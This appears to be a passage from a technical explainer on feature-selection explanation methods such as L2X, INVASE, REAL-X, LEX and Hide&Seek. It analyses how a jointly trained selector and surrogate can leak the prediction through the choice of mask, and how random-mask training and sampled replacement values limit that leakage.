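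The selector can reveal the answer through its choice of features, whatever their values are. For a black box that answers only "high risk" or "low risk", it could keep nothing for low-risk patients and age for high-risk ones. The doctor would then see age given as the reason for every high-risk prediction, including those that had nothing to do with age. INVASE decides at random whether to keep each feature, with a separate draw for each, but it can still produce any mask with certainty by setting the probabilities to 0 and 1. L2X did something close to this kind of encoding on images of handwritten digits, with one pixel per image.

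Most black boxes output probabilities, so Lemma 1 does not apply to them directly. Lemma 3, in the appendix of the same paper, covers this case. The number of masks that keep at most J features is

C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, J),

where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of D. If this is at least as large as the number of different predictions the surrogate has to make, each prediction can have its own mask. For the hospital's twenty measurements, 211 masks keep two features or fewer. That is more than enough for every whole percentage from 0 to 100. Allowing three features gives 1,351 masks, enough for steps of a tenth of a percent. An image of 784 pixels has more than 300,000 masks of two pixels or fewer.

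Lemma 3 proves that such a code exists but, unlike Lemma 1, does not prove that the code is better than every other selection. If one measurement determines a patient's risk, a selector that doesn't encode the answer in its choice of features can keep just that measurement and score better than a code that needs two features for the same patient.

### How the switch disappears

A selector can also mislead less blatantly, by keeping features that matter and leaving out the one that made them matter. Lemma 2 is about control-flow features, which determine which other features the label depends on. The bit c is one, and so is troponin in the chest-pain example from Jethani and colleagues, because it determines whether the label depends on the heart scan or the chest X-ray.

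The lemma assumes that the label comes from a decision tree. Control-flow features determine which branch a record takes, and each branch ends in a leaf, where some set of features determines the odds of each label. No two leaves may use the same set, though the sets can overlap. In one of the paper's examples, the sign of feature 11 determines whether the label depends on features 1 to 8 or on features 4 to 10.

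The proof compares two selectors. One keeps every feature on the record's path through the tree, including the control-flow features, and the other keeps only the features at the leaf. Because each leaf has a different set of features, the second selector's choice identifies the leaf the record reached, so the surrogate can apply the right odds. Both selectors therefore reach the same log-likelihood, that of the true distribution given the full record. The second keeps fewer features, so it has a lower penalty and scores better on the joint objective.

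In the hospital, this selector would show the heart scan for some patients and the chest X-ray for others, but never troponin. Each explanation would look reasonable by itself, but a doctor reading them could not learn that troponin matters for every patient, or why two similar patients got different explanations.

The proof compares only these two selectors, so it shows that keeping the whole path is not optimal, but a third selector might do better than both. L2X also has no penalty per feature, so its objective favors leaving out the switch only when k is too small to fit it in. When k is large enough, the objective is the same with or without the switch.

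### Features that matter only through a threshold

Lemma 2 does not cover a tree in which two leaves use the same features. Suppose the black box uses the heart scan for every patient, but in a different way when troponin is raised. Keeping only the scan would then no longer reveal the branch. Theorem A.1 of Ellinson and colleagues shows that joint training can still hide troponin for at least some patients.

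The theorem applies to any feature whose values can be partitioned into cells so that only the cell matters for predicting the label. For troponin, the cells might be "normal" and "raised". The exact assumption is that the label depends on the feature's value when all the other features are known, but not when the cell is also known. The label can be a number or one of any number of classes.

The proof starts from the selector that minimizes the loss when p(y | x_S) is the distribution given the kept values and nothing else. Ellinson and colleagues assume that λ is small enough for this selector to keep every important feature, so it always keeps troponin. A second selector is identical except that it drops troponin whenever it is raised, and its surrogate treats a blank in troponin's place as meaning "raised". For patients with raised troponin, the predictions are as good as before, because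 only whether troponin is raised matters, and the explanation is one feature shorter. For everyone else nothing changes. The new pair therefore has a lower loss, so the original selector cannot minimize the loss used in joint training.

The blank can stand for any cell. If it stands for the most common one, joint training can hide the feature at least as often as the feature's value falls in that cell (Corollary A.2). One example in the paper is a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. If 70% of days are warm, the selector can leave out temperature on 70% of days without making its predictions less accurate. For a switch that depends on the sign of a standard normal variable, as in Syn4 to Syn6, the figure is 50%.

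The theorem requires that removed features be replaced with a value the surrogate can recognize as a blank. For a continuous feature, any constant works, including zero, because the feature takes that exact value with probability zero. Zero doesn't work for a binary feature, because removing a bit that is already 0 leaves the surrogate's input unchanged. The selector can therefore remove every 0 in the record to lower its penalty while still giving the surrogate all the information.

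The three-bit example doesn't quite meet the theorem's assumption, since c is irrelevant when a and b agree, but the same trick works there. It also allows a comparison of the different strategies:

| Selector | Keeps when c = 1 | Keeps when c = 0 | Average number of bits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the switch | a and c | b and c | 2 |
| Drops the switch in one cell (Theorem A.1) | a | b and c | 1.5 |
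| Never keeps the switch (Lemma 2) | a | b | 1 |
| Sends a code (Lemma 3) | c if a = 1, otherwise nothing | c if b = 1, otherwise nothing | 0.5 |

When blanked features are recognizable, a joint surrogate reaches −0.325 with all four selectors, so a penalty on the number of features favours the last selector. With that selector, the surrogate outputs 0.9 for label 1 if any feature was kept and 0.1 if none was. The surrogate ignores the value of the switch, c, but c still appears in half of the explanations. This makes them look better than those in the third row, where c never appears. Explanations that often include the switch are therefore not necessarily faithful.

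### What training reaches

These results all concern the optimum. Ellinson and colleagues say that Corollary A.2 is an existence result, and that training may get stuck in a local minimum and never reach the trick. The rate in the corollary is also not a maximum, since other selectors in the three-bit table hide c for every record.

If training always ended at the solution described by Lemma 2, joint methods would never select the switch in Syn4 to Syn6. In 2021, Jethani and colleagues measured how often these methods selected it, using networks with two or three hidden layers. BASE-X is a joint method they built for comparison.

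| Dataset | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% |
| Syn5 | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% |
| Syn6 | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% |

The switch matters for every record, so each of these figures should be 100%. They are also well above zero, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to incomplete optimization in INVASE and, in L2X, to a k large enough to leave room for the switch. The second explanation only partly accounts for the 61.5% on Syn6. L2X kept five features there and each leaf uses four, leaving one spare place. If L2X filled that place at random, it would choose the switch about one time in seven. The switch must therefore have been useful, perhaps because the surrogate had not fully learned to infer from the mask which rule applied.

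In 2026 Ellinson and colleagues ran each dataset 20 times and found median rates of about 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. They read the closeness to 50% as support for their corollary. That is plausible for INVASE, although a selector that dropped the switch from a random half of the records would get the same figure. It is hard to conclude anything from the L2X result, because L2X had to pick five of the 11 features and random guessing would therefore include the switch 45% of the time. L2X also missed many of the other relevant features in these runs.

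INVASE's results also vary considerably between runs. When Ellinson and colleagues gave all pairs of features a correlation of 0.1 and ran INVASE once on each of the three datasets, it selected the switch for only 5.9% of records on average, close to the zero in Lemma 2. With a correlation of 0.2, it selected the switch for 72%. One run per dataset at each setting can't show whether the correlation caused the difference, but training evidently sometimes comes close to the solution that never selects the switch.

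In the 20-run experiment, INVASE found 90%, 83% and 90% of the relevant features on Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6. Ellinson and colleagues then added the switch by hand wherever INVASE had left it out, and the rates rose to 99.9%, 99.8% and 99.9%. The switch was practically the only relevant feature that INVASE missed.

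## The case for training the surrogate on random masks: REAL-X

Joint training fails because the surrogate trains only on masks that the selector chose. In 2021, Jethani and colleagues replaced those masks with random ones. Their method, REAL-X, removes each feature of each training record independently with probability one half, and the surrogate learns to predict the label from the features that remain. The selector trains against this surrogate but cannot change it, so the two networks cannot jointly learn a code.

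In the two-bit hospital record, random masking keeps troponin and removes the scan for a quarter of patients, regardless of what the scan showed. Among patients whose masked record is "raised troponin, scan missing", 90% therefore have an abnormal scan, so the surrogate's best output is 0.9, not the 1 that joint training allowed.

### Why the best surrogate is p(y | x_S)

Write r for a coin-flip mask and R for the set of features it keeps. The surrogate q is trained to maximize

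E[ log q(y | x_R, r) ],

where the average runs over records, labels and masks. The proof that the best q equals p(y | x_R) for every R has four steps.

1. With D features there are 2^D masks, and each comes up with probability 1/2^D. The objective is therefore a sum over masks, in which each term is 1/2^D times the average log-likelihood on the records that received that mask.
2. The coin flips do not depend on the record or its label, so the records that receive a given mask are a random sample of all records. Each term is thus an average over the whole population, with R held fixed.
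3. The surrogate can tell which features are missing, so a flexible enough network can apply a different rule for each mask. Improving the rule for one mask does not worsen another, and the sum is largest when every term is.
4. For a fixed R, the log-likelihood is a strictly proper score, so its average is highest when q is p(y | x_R).

Only the second step of the proof requires the mask to be independent of the record. If the selector chose the masks, each term would cover only the records for which it chose that mask, and the fourth step would give p(y | x_S, S was chosen) instead. The coins need not be fair. Covert and colleagues point out that in principle any distribution would work, as long as it does not depend on the record and gives every mask some probability.

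They also cover surrogates that imitate a black box instead of predicting observed labels. The same steps then give the black box's average output over all records that share the kept values, the quantity that conditional sampling estimates.

### What changes for the selector

The three-bit example shows how much the surrogate's training matters. Suppose each kept bit costs 0.05, and score each of the four earlier selectors by its expected log-likelihood minus this cost:

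| Selector | Average number of bits kept | Score with a joint surrogate | Score with a random-mask surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the switch, c | 2 | −0.425 | −0.425 |
| Drops c when c = 1 | 1.5 | −0.400 | −0.458 |
| Never keeps c | 1 | −0.375 | −0.491 |
| Sends a code | 0.5 | −0.350 | −0.718 |

The ranking reverses with the random-mask surrogate. This surrogate outputs 0.5 when it receives only c or nothing, because neither input carries information about the label, so the code does worst of all.

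The penalty per selected bit must still be low enough for the explanations to include the switch, c. With the random-mask surrogate, the first well-chosen bit adds 0.252 to the log-likelihood and the second adds 0.116. If the penalty is between those two figures, the best selector keeps only a when c = 1 and only b when c = 0, so the explanations again omit c. The surrogate can no longer use the choice of mask as a code, but that choice can still depend on a bit the selector hides, so training on random masks doesn't eliminate all encoding.

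### Training the two networks

REAL-X has two objectives:

surrogate: maximize E[ log q(y | x_R) ], with R from coin flips;

selector: maximize E[ log q(y | x_S) − λ |S| ], with S drawn from the selector.

The selector outputs a separate probability of keeping each feature, as in INVASE. Each training step draws two masks for each labelled record in a batch, one by coin flips and one from the selector's probabilities. The coin-flip masks update only the surrogate, and the selector's masks update only the selector. The joint method BASE-X uses the same kind of gradients and the same penalty, so a difference between it and REAL-X is unlikely to come from the optimizer.

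The gradient of the selector's penalty can be calculated exactly, because the expected number of kept features is the sum of the selector's probabilities. The gradient of the log-likelihood is harder to calculate because the log-likelihood depends on hard masks. For this, REAL-X uses REBAR, a technique from 2017 that combines INVASE's noisy gradient for hard masks with the smoother gradient of L2X's soft masks.

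For a feature with probability p of being kept, REBAR draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

t = log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u)).

The hard mask keeps the feature if t is positive, which happens with probability p. The soft mask divides t by a temperature of 0.1 and maps the result to a weight between 0 and 1. If p is 0.7 and u is 0.4, then t is 0.44, so the hard mask keeps the feature and the soft mask gives it a weight of 0.99.

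Let s be the hard mask, z the soft mask from the same draw, and z̃ a second soft mask, redrawn so that it rounds to s. If h is the surrogate's log-likelihood under a mask and π(s) is the probability of drawing s, the estimated gradient is

[h(s) − h(z̃)] ∇ log π(s) + ∇h(z) − ∇h(z̃).

The first term is INVASE's kind of gradient with the soft mask's score subtracted. Because s and z̃ are nearly the same mask, the difference is usually small, and so is the noise. INVASE's baseline also subtracts something, but it subtracts the same amount for every mask of a record, whereas h(z̃) follows the particular mask. Subtracting h(z̃) would bias the gradient, and the last two terms cancel that bias on average. (The surrogate never trains on soft masks, but its mistakes on them only add noise.)

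The user still has to choose λ. On the synthetic datasets, Jethani and colleagues tried seven values from 0.05 to 0.25 and kept the one with the best accuracy. On images, they chose the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping accuracy within 5% of that of a model trained on the full image.

The surrogate's objective does not involve the selector, so the surrogate can be trained first and then frozen. *Learning Accurate ML Explanations with Real-X and Eval-X*, a plain-language account of the method, describes it this way, while the algorithm in the 2021 paper updates both networks in every step. Jethani and colleagues tried both approaches on Syn4 to Syn6, and the selections were about equally predictive. A surrogate trained first can be reused to train several selectors with different values of λ.

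### EVAL-X: the same model as a judge

A surrogate trained on random masks can also evaluate selections made by other methods. Jethani and colleagues train a separate network for this, EVAL-X, with the same objective as REAL-X's surrogate but no selector. They give it the features that a method selected and measure how well it predicts the label.

EVAL-X has never trained on the method's masks, so it cannot have learned a code from them. When L2X selected one pixel per handwritten digit, its own surrogate classified 96% of the digits correctly. EVAL-X classified 11.4% correctly from the same pixels, which is about as accurate as guessing among ten digits.

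The alternatives to EVAL-X have known faults. Post-hoc accuracy is measured by running the black box on blanked inputs, which it never trained on. ROAR, a test from 2019, avoids this by retraining a model on the selected features, but the retrained model can also learn to read the prediction from which features were selected. EVAL-X has a weakness too in comparisons that include REAL-X, because REAL-X's selector trained against a near copy of EVAL-X.

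To check whether EVAL-X comes close to p(y | x_S), Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for every subset of the 11 features in Syn4 to Syn6. That took 2,048 models per dataset. They scored each method's selections twice, once with EVAL-X and once with the model for the selected subset. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Each cell gives the EVAL-X figure first:

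| Selections from | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 0.774 / 0.798 | 0.804 / 0.807 | 0.873 / 0.876 |
| BASE-X | 0.762 / 0.773 | 0.773 / 0.777 | 0.867 / 0.870 |
| INVASE | 0.740 / 0.767 | 0.783 / 0.788 | 0.868 / 0.870 |
| L2X | 0.742 / 0.759 | 0.771 / 0.776 | 0.848 / 0.849 |

EVAL-X's figures are always lower than those from the separate models, by at most 0.005 on Syn5 and Syn6 but by up to 0.027 on Syn4. Jethani and colleagues conclude that the gap is small and that the trend among the methods holds. REAL-X does come first in every column under both evaluations. On Syn4, though, L2X scores slightly higher than INVASE with EVAL-X but lower with the separate models, so EVAL-X's errors there are large enough to reorder methods with similar scores.

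### Predicting the label without filling in the record

REAL-X's surrogate outputs a probability for the label without generating values for the removed features. When the scan is removed, the zero or other constant in its place only marks it as missing.

A generative model can also estimate the same quantity, through conditional sampling. It learns the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones, draws several complete records and averages the black box's outputs on them. For a patient with raised troponin in the two-bit record, the average is again 0.9, which the surrogate learns to output directly.

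Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, built both versions for Shapley values, the single-feature contributions that SHAP estimates. They describe the surrogate as more stable and better performing, and the generative model as more flexible. The generative model is more flexible partly because it describes only the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that researchers could fit one good generative model to a popular dataset and reuse it for any black box. A surrogate has to be retrained for each new black box, but it needs only one pass per subset, while the generative model requires running the black box on many samples.

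### One network for every subset

The proof assumes a surrogate flexible enough to predict correctly from every subset of features. Ellinson and colleagues object that this assumption is demanding, since the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. One of the original arguments for joint training was that it avoids this burden.

The number of possible masks varies enormously between datasets. On the synthetic datasets, Jethani and colleagues made 1,000 passes through 10,000 records, so each of the 2,048 masks came up nearly 5,000 times on average. On the handwritten digits, they made 500 passes through 60,000 images, or 30 million masks. An image of 784 pixels has about 10^236 possible masks, so the surrogate almost certainly never trained on the same one twice.

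For images, the surrogate has to generalize from the masks it trained on to others. This may work, because removing one more pixel usually changes the best prediction very little. But the check with 2,048 models is no evidence that it does, because the datasets were small enough for the surrogate to train on every mask. Nobody could repeat that check on images, since even the hospital's twenty measurements would require more than a million models.

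### When a blank looks like a value

The third step of the proof also assumes that the surrogate can identify which features are missing. Similarly, *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) argues that, for ordinary missing data, filling gaps and then predicting is optimal only if the predictor can identify which values were filled in.

Filling with zeros breaks this assumption for binary features. In the two-bit record, the input (1, 0) could mean that the scan was normal or that the mask removed it. With coin-flip masks, 11.25% of all training inputs are (1, 0) because the patient had both signs and the mask removed the scan. Another 2.5% are (1, 0) because the patient had raised troponin and a normal scan. A surrogate that receives only the two numbers does best by outputting 0.82 for every (1, 0) input, but the right answer is 0.9 when the scan is missing and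 0 when it is normal.

Continuous features are almost never exactly zero, so in theory the problem disappears for them, but in practice the ideal surrogate is still hard to approximate. In Syn2, the probability of label 1 is about 0.98 when all four relevant features are very close to zero, and about 0.56 when all four are missing. Filling in missing features with zeros makes the network's inputs almost identical in these two cases, so the ideal surrogate's output has to jump from one probability to the other.

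In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) raise such jumps as one of their main objections to REAL-X. They argue that if the surrogate approximates p(y | x_S) badly, nothing guarantees that the selected features are meaningful. They cite *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) for the claim that the ideal predictor is discontinuous when missing values are filled with a constant.

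The theorem about discontinuity in that paper applies to replacing each missing value with its expected value given the others, not with a constant. For constant filling, Le Morvan and colleagues claim only that the ideal predictor may be discontinuous. They also cite an earlier result that it can be complicated even for simple data. If the outcome is a linear function of d features, the ideal predictor after constant filling can consist of 2^d linear pieces.

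Their experiments suggest that discontinuity alone need not do much harm. They generated records with 50 features and deleted half of the values, in some runs completely at random, as coin-flip masks do. Ordinary neural networks can represent only continuous functions, but they came close to the best possible predictions in every setting when the missing values were replaced with their exact expected values. Learning was harder with simpler replacements, the simplest of which is a constant.

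One remedy is to replace masked features with a constant that never occurs in the data. Jethani and colleagues recommend this, but Senetaire and colleagues point out that Jethani's experiments all used zero, which lies in the middle of the synthetic data. Senetaire and colleagues also found that constants far outside the data's usual range made the selections worse.

Giving the surrogate the mask as an additional input is simpler. Covert and colleagues did this for census data and found that their surrogate matched the original model better. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes the same change because it lets the network distinguish real zeros from blanks without a special constant. The extra input is harmless here, unlike in INVASE, because a mask made by coin flips contains no information about the record.

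### Few coin-flip masks are sparse

A mask drawn by flipping a fair coin for each feature keeps about half of them, but a useful explanation keeps only a few. With twenty measurements, only 0.6% of these masks keep four or fewer. With 784 pixels, about 95% of masks keep between 364 and 420, and a mask of ten pixels will never come up in practice. The penalty therefore pushes the selector towards the subsets on which the surrogate has had the least training.

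Ellinson and colleagues think this is probably why REAL-X predicted labels less well than the other selector methods in some of their 2026 experiments. Its predictions were best when it kept the most features and quickly got worse as λ rose. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because a high λ also makes the selector drop features that matter, which would worsen the predictions of even a perfect surrogate. They did not retrain REAL-X with sparser masks, which would have separated the two causes.

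A poorly trained surrogate could also distort which features are selected. If it predicts badly from three features and better from five, the selector may add two irrelevant features to produce a mask the surrogate handles better. Jethani and colleagues found that REAL-X selected somewhat more irrelevant features than INVASE and BASE-X, which they attribute to the requirement to predict well from random selections.

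The proof holds for any distribution that covers all masks, so another distribution can easily replace the fair coin flips. Covert and colleagues draw the number of features to keep uniformly from zero to all of them, then choose that many features at random. With twenty features, 24% of these masks keep four or fewer, and any particular set of four comes up about ten times as often as with fair coins. The surrogate trains less on masks that keep about half of the features, but a selector with a large penalty per feature rarely produces those.

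## The case for replacing removed features with sampled values

Random-mask training still replaces removed features with a constant, but it trains the surrogate to interpret inputs with features missing. In 2023, Senetaire and colleagues argued against using a constant at all, because it marks which features were removed, and a jointly trained selector and surrogate can use those marks as a code. They proposed filling each gap with a plausible value and averaging the surrogate's predictions over many such fills. The surrogate then always receives a complete record, so any ordinary classifier can serve as the surrogate, including the black box itself.

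### One likelihood for several methods

Their framework, LEX (short for "latent variable as explanation"), treats the mask as an unobserved random quantity in a statistical model. For each patient, the selector draws a set S of features to keep, and an imputation scheme fills the gaps to make a complete record x̃. The surrogate q then computes a probability for the label from x̃. If π(S | x) is the selector's probability of choosing S, the model's prediction is

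p(y | x) = Σ_S π(S | x) E[ q(y | x̃) ],

where the expectation is over the fills. Training maximizes the logarithm of this probability on the observed labels, minus a penalty λ for the size of S. To explain a black box, the user replaces the observed labels with the black box's outputs. Without a penalty or a fixed limit on S, the selector could simply keep everything.

L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all fit this description:

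| Method | How the selector draws a mask | What limits its size | What fills the gaps | How the surrogate trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | A set of fixed size | The size, k | Zero | With the selector |
| INVASE | One coin per feature | A price per feature | Zero | With the selector |
| REAL-X | One coin per feature | A price per feature | Zero | On random masks |
| LEX, main experiments | A set of fixed size | The share of features kept | Sampled values | With the selector, except on photographs of faces |

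The older methods match LEX only approximately, because they average the logarithm of the prediction over masks, while LEX takes the logarithm of the average. If two equally likely masks give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the true label, the average of the logarithms is −0.65 and the logarithm of the average is −0.51. The average of the logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average, so Senetaire and colleagues describe the older objectives as lower bounds on a LEX likelihood. They train on a tighter bound, which averages the predictions from ten masks, with one fill each, before taking the logarithm.

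Putting the methods in one framework lets researchers change one part and hold the rest fixed. Senetaire and colleagues used this to compare ways of filling in removed features, keeping the selector, gradient estimator and number of features the same.

### Averaging over the fills

Sampling works because of a basic rule of probability. If x_U stands for the removed values,

p(y | x_S) = ∫ p(y | x_S, x_U) p(x_U | x_S) dx_U.

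The right-hand side contains a prediction from a complete record and the distribution of the removed values given the kept ones. A good classifier supplies the prediction and a conditional sampler supplies the distribution, so neither has to use labels to learn a separate rule for every mask.

The averaging has to come after the prediction. In Syn2, averaging many fills for the four relevant features sets them all to zero, and the probability of label 1 is then 0.98. Predicting from each fill separately and then averaging the predictions gives about 0.56, which is the correct probability when all four features are missing.

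Some recent work still averages the fills before running the classifier, because this takes less computation. Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, compared ways of computing Shapley values for recordings of movement, heart signals and sound. On their synthetic data, they averaged five fills into one record and ran the classifier once. They note that this generally differs from averaging predictions. Their comparison is consistent because they defined the correct answers in the same way, but running the classifier on an averaged record does not estimate p(y | x_S).

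### Where the sampled values come from

In the synthetic datasets, the features are independent standard normal variables, so drawing the removed features from a standard normal distribution samples exactly from their conditional distribution given the features that are kept. For other data, this conditional distribution has to be estimated with a model.

A Gaussian mixture is one of the simplest models for sampling removed features. It describes the data as a blend of several groups, with features that vary independently within each group. The sampler uses the kept values to calculate how likely the record is to belong to each group, draws a group using those probabilities, and then draws the missing values from that group.

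A mixture of only two groups can reproduce a strong correlation. In the two-bit hospital record, suppose half of the patients belong to a group in which each sign is present with probability 0.947, and half to a group in which each is present with probability 0.053. The signs are independent within each group. A patient with raised troponin belongs to the first group with probability 0.947, so a sampled scan is abnormal with probability 0.947² + 0.053², or 0.9, which is the correct value. With only one group, troponin would have no effect on the sampled scan, and the probability would be 0.5.

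Senetaire and colleagues tried several ways to sample an image's missing pixels. One finds the cluster of images that best matches the kept pixels and copies the missing pixels from a random image in that cluster. The copied pixels look real, but they fit the kept pixels only as well as the cluster does. Another copies them from an image chosen at random from the whole set, which is marginal sampling of the whole missing block. For photographs of faces, they used VAEAC, a neural network trained to fill arbitrary gaps. It turns the kept pixels into a distribution over short numerical codes, draws a code and decodes it into the missing pixels.

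Sampling makes the selector harder to train. L2X passes soft masks to its surrogate, but a sampler requires each feature to be either present or missing, not 70% missing. LEX therefore uses a hard mask to complete the record and calculates the gradient as though the mask had been soft, a substitution called a straight-through estimator.

### Hide&Seek

Hide&Seek, the method that Ellinson and colleagues published in 2026, does let a feature be 70% missing. Its selector gives each feature a weight m between 0 and 1, and the surrogate receives

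z = m x + (1 − m) x̂,

where x̂ is a random draw. If a patient's standardized troponin is 2.0, the draw is −0.5 and m is 0.8, the surrogate receives 1.5. Every step is smooth, so ordinary backpropagation can train both networks together. After training, a feature counts as selected if its weight is above 0.5.

The program draws each replacement value from that feature's marginal distribution. In each pass through the data, it shuffles every column separately, so a patient's replacement troponin value comes from one patient and the replacement scan from another.

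The penalty on the weights starts near zero and grows with the square of the time elapsed, up to a maximum λ_max:

λ_t = (t/T)² λ_max,

where t is the current pass and T the total. With the λ_max of 0.3 used on the synthetic data, the penalty is only 0.075 halfway through training. A heavy penalty at the start can trap the selector in a poor solution, because it discards features before the surrogate has learned to use them. A penalty that grew in proportion to time did clearly worse in their tests.

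Blending can reveal the value of a binary feature that the explanation lists as removed. Suppose m is 0.1. If the patient's bit is 1 and the sampled bit is 0, the surrogate receives 0.1. If the bits are reversed, it receives 0.9, and if they match, it receives 0 or 1. A surrogate that has learned that m is 0.1 can therefore recover the original bit every time, while the penalty is only a tenth of its full value. Continuous features can't be decoded exactly in this way, because many combinations of original and sampled values give the same blend. Most of the features in the Hide&Seek experiments were continuous.

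### Does conditional sampling make leakage impossible?

Ellinson and colleagues give an argument that it does, for masks of zeros and ones. Let Z be the completed record. If the removed values come from their distribution given the kept ones, then

p(Z) = p(x_S) p(x_U | x_S) = p(X).

Completed records then have the same distribution as real ones. The researchers conclude that the surrogate cannot distinguish original values from sampled ones, and that leakage is "theoretically impossible" in this idealized version of the method.

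The argument holds if S is fixed in advance or chosen at random. But the selector chooses S based on the record. Among the records where it chose a particular S, the kept values no longer follow p(x_S), and the removed values no longer follow p(x_U | x_S).

A single feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose the feature is distributed symmetrically around zero and is independent of everything else, so conditional and marginal sampling are the same. Suppose also that the selector removes the feature whenever its value is positive.

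| Original value | What the selector does | Value the surrogate receives | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Removes it | Positive | 25% |
| Positive | Removes it | Negative | 25% |
| Negative | Keeps it | Negative | 50% |

A positive value can only be a replacement, so the original must have been positive. If the surrogate receives a negative value, the original was negative with probability 2/3. Three quarters of the values the surrogate receives are negative, compared with half in the real data, so p(Z) differs from p(X) even though the sampler is perfect.

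Ellinson and colleagues also tried replacing removed features with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features. Swapping any fixed set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged. They acknowledge that this guarantee fails in their method because the selected set depends on the data. The same objection applies to their argument about conditional sampling.

### How much a code is worth

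To see how much this leak matters, suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.9 when the feature is positive and 0.1 when it is negative. The table compares the selector above with one that removes the feature by coin flip. Both keep the feature for half the records, and in each case a jointly trained surrogate predicts as accurately as its input allows.

| When the selector removes the feature | Expected log-likelihood with a blank | Expected log-likelihood with one random draw |
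|---|---|---|
| By coin flip | −0.509 | −0.611 |
| Whenever it is positive | −0.325 | −0.574 |

Choosing by sign gains 0.184 with a blank but only 0.037 with a random draw, so sampling removes about four fifths of the benefit of the code in this example. With a blank, the selector can hide the feature half of the time without losing any accuracy, as in Theorem A.1. Hiding it loses so much accuracy with a random draw that either always keeping the feature or never keeping it scores better than choosing by sign, whatever the penalty per feature.

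The three-bit example gives a similar result. The label follows bit a when c = 1 and bit b when c = 0, with 90% reliability, and each kept bit costs 0.05. These are the scores of the four earlier selectors with a jointly trained surrogate:

| Selector | Gaps left blank | Gaps filled with one random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the switch, c | −0.425 | −0.425 |
| Drops c when c = 1 | −0.400 | −0.525 |
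| Never keeps c | −0.375 | −0.559 |
| Sends a code | −0.350 | −0.718 |

Sampling reverses the ranking, as random-mask training did, without giving up joint training. It destroys the code in the last row completely.

The third row shows a second fault in the argument. That selector keeps a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and replaces the other two values with fair coin flips. The completed records have the same distribution as real ones, so the condition p(Z) = p(X) holds. Yet they carry 0.184 nats of information about the label, while a record in which only a is real, or only b, carries 0.082. The extra information comes from c, which the selector never shows. A surrogate can use it without knowing which values are original, because leakage depends on how the completed record relates to the label as well as on whether the record looks real.

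Averaging over many fills, as LEX does, can increase the benefit of hiding a feature, because it removes the noise that a single random fill adds to the prediction. With averaging, the best surrogate for the symmetric feature outputs 1 for positive values and 0.2 for negative ones, so its average when the feature is removed is 0.6. An honest surrogate would average 0.5, since nothing is known about the feature's sign. The expected log-likelihood is −0.457, compared with −0.509 for the honest surrogate. When the penalty for keeping the feature is between about 0.26 and 0.47, removing it whenever it is positive beats both always keeping it and never keeping it. With an honest surrogate, this strategy never beats both alternatives.

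Senetaire and colleagues claim less than Ellinson and colleagues, because their method of sampling several replacement values is meant to minimize encoding, not to rule it out. Ellinson and colleagues also make a weaker claim about the marginal draws they actually use. They say these are much harder to exploit than a constant, and the examples support this.

### Marginal draws in joint training

When features are correlated, marginal draws create unusual combinations that a jointly trained surrogate can learn to recognize. In the two-bit record, suppose the selector always keeps troponin and removes the scan for a random half of patients. The surrogate then receives raised troponin with a normal scan for 15% of patients. The scan is the patient's own for 2.5% of all patients and a marginal draw for 12.5%. So when the surrogate receives this combination, the probability that the scan is a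 replacement is 83%. With conditional sampling it would be 50%, as for any other combination.

Ellinson and colleagues argue that such differences are hard to exploit, because the surrogate must first learn the joint distribution of the features and then detect values that do not fit it. With two bits, the surrogate only has to learn a few frequencies, but the task is much harder with many weakly correlated continuous features. Ellinson and colleagues report no sign of leakage in their experiments, even with strong correlations.

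Joint training also reduces the harm done by marginal draws that match the kept values poorly. If the selector always removes the scan, a fixed black box that receives marginal draws in its place outputs 0.5 on average for patients with raised troponin. A surrogate trained on the same records learns to ignore the scan, because it is noise, and outputs 0.9.

### Running the black box on completed records

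A fixed black box cannot adapt to how the selector chooses features. Suppose the black box outputs 0.9 when a feature distributed symmetrically around zero is positive, and 0.1 when it is negative. Whenever the selector removes that feature, the black box's output averaged over the sampled replacements is 0.5, regardless of the selector's rule. The selector's choice of mask can still depend on the values it hides, but the black box cannot infer those values from the mask.

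LEX allows this arrangement, and the experiment on faces came close to it. Senetaire and colleagues trained a classifier, froze it, and then trained the selector against it. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) also uses a fixed predictor, but has no selector. It replaces a patient's removed features with values from the training records that are most similar on the kept features.

A fixed black box also cannot adapt to unrealistic replacement values. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes missingness bias, in which models misclassify inputs whose removed features are replaced with a constant value, even when the relevant features are still present. Sampling avoids this bias only if the completed records resemble real ones, so the quality of the explanation depends on the sampler.

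### Testing the sampler on the gaps it has to fill

A sampler may fill one kind of gap well and another badly. Papillon and colleagues tested this by hiding one part of a recording at a time, averaging eight fills and correlating the average with the hidden values. As controls, they copied the most similar visible part and ran the same sampler with everything hidden. A sampler that does no better than the controls has not been shown to use the visible data.

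They tested VAEAC and a second type of generative model, known as flow matching. These are the correlations:

| What was hidden | The two samplers | Copying a similar part | Sampler with everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 12 leads of a heart recording | 0.95–0.96 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| A quarter of the time, in all 12 leads | 0.05–0.10 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| One joint of a walking person | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
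| One frequency band of a sound | 0.87–0.88 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

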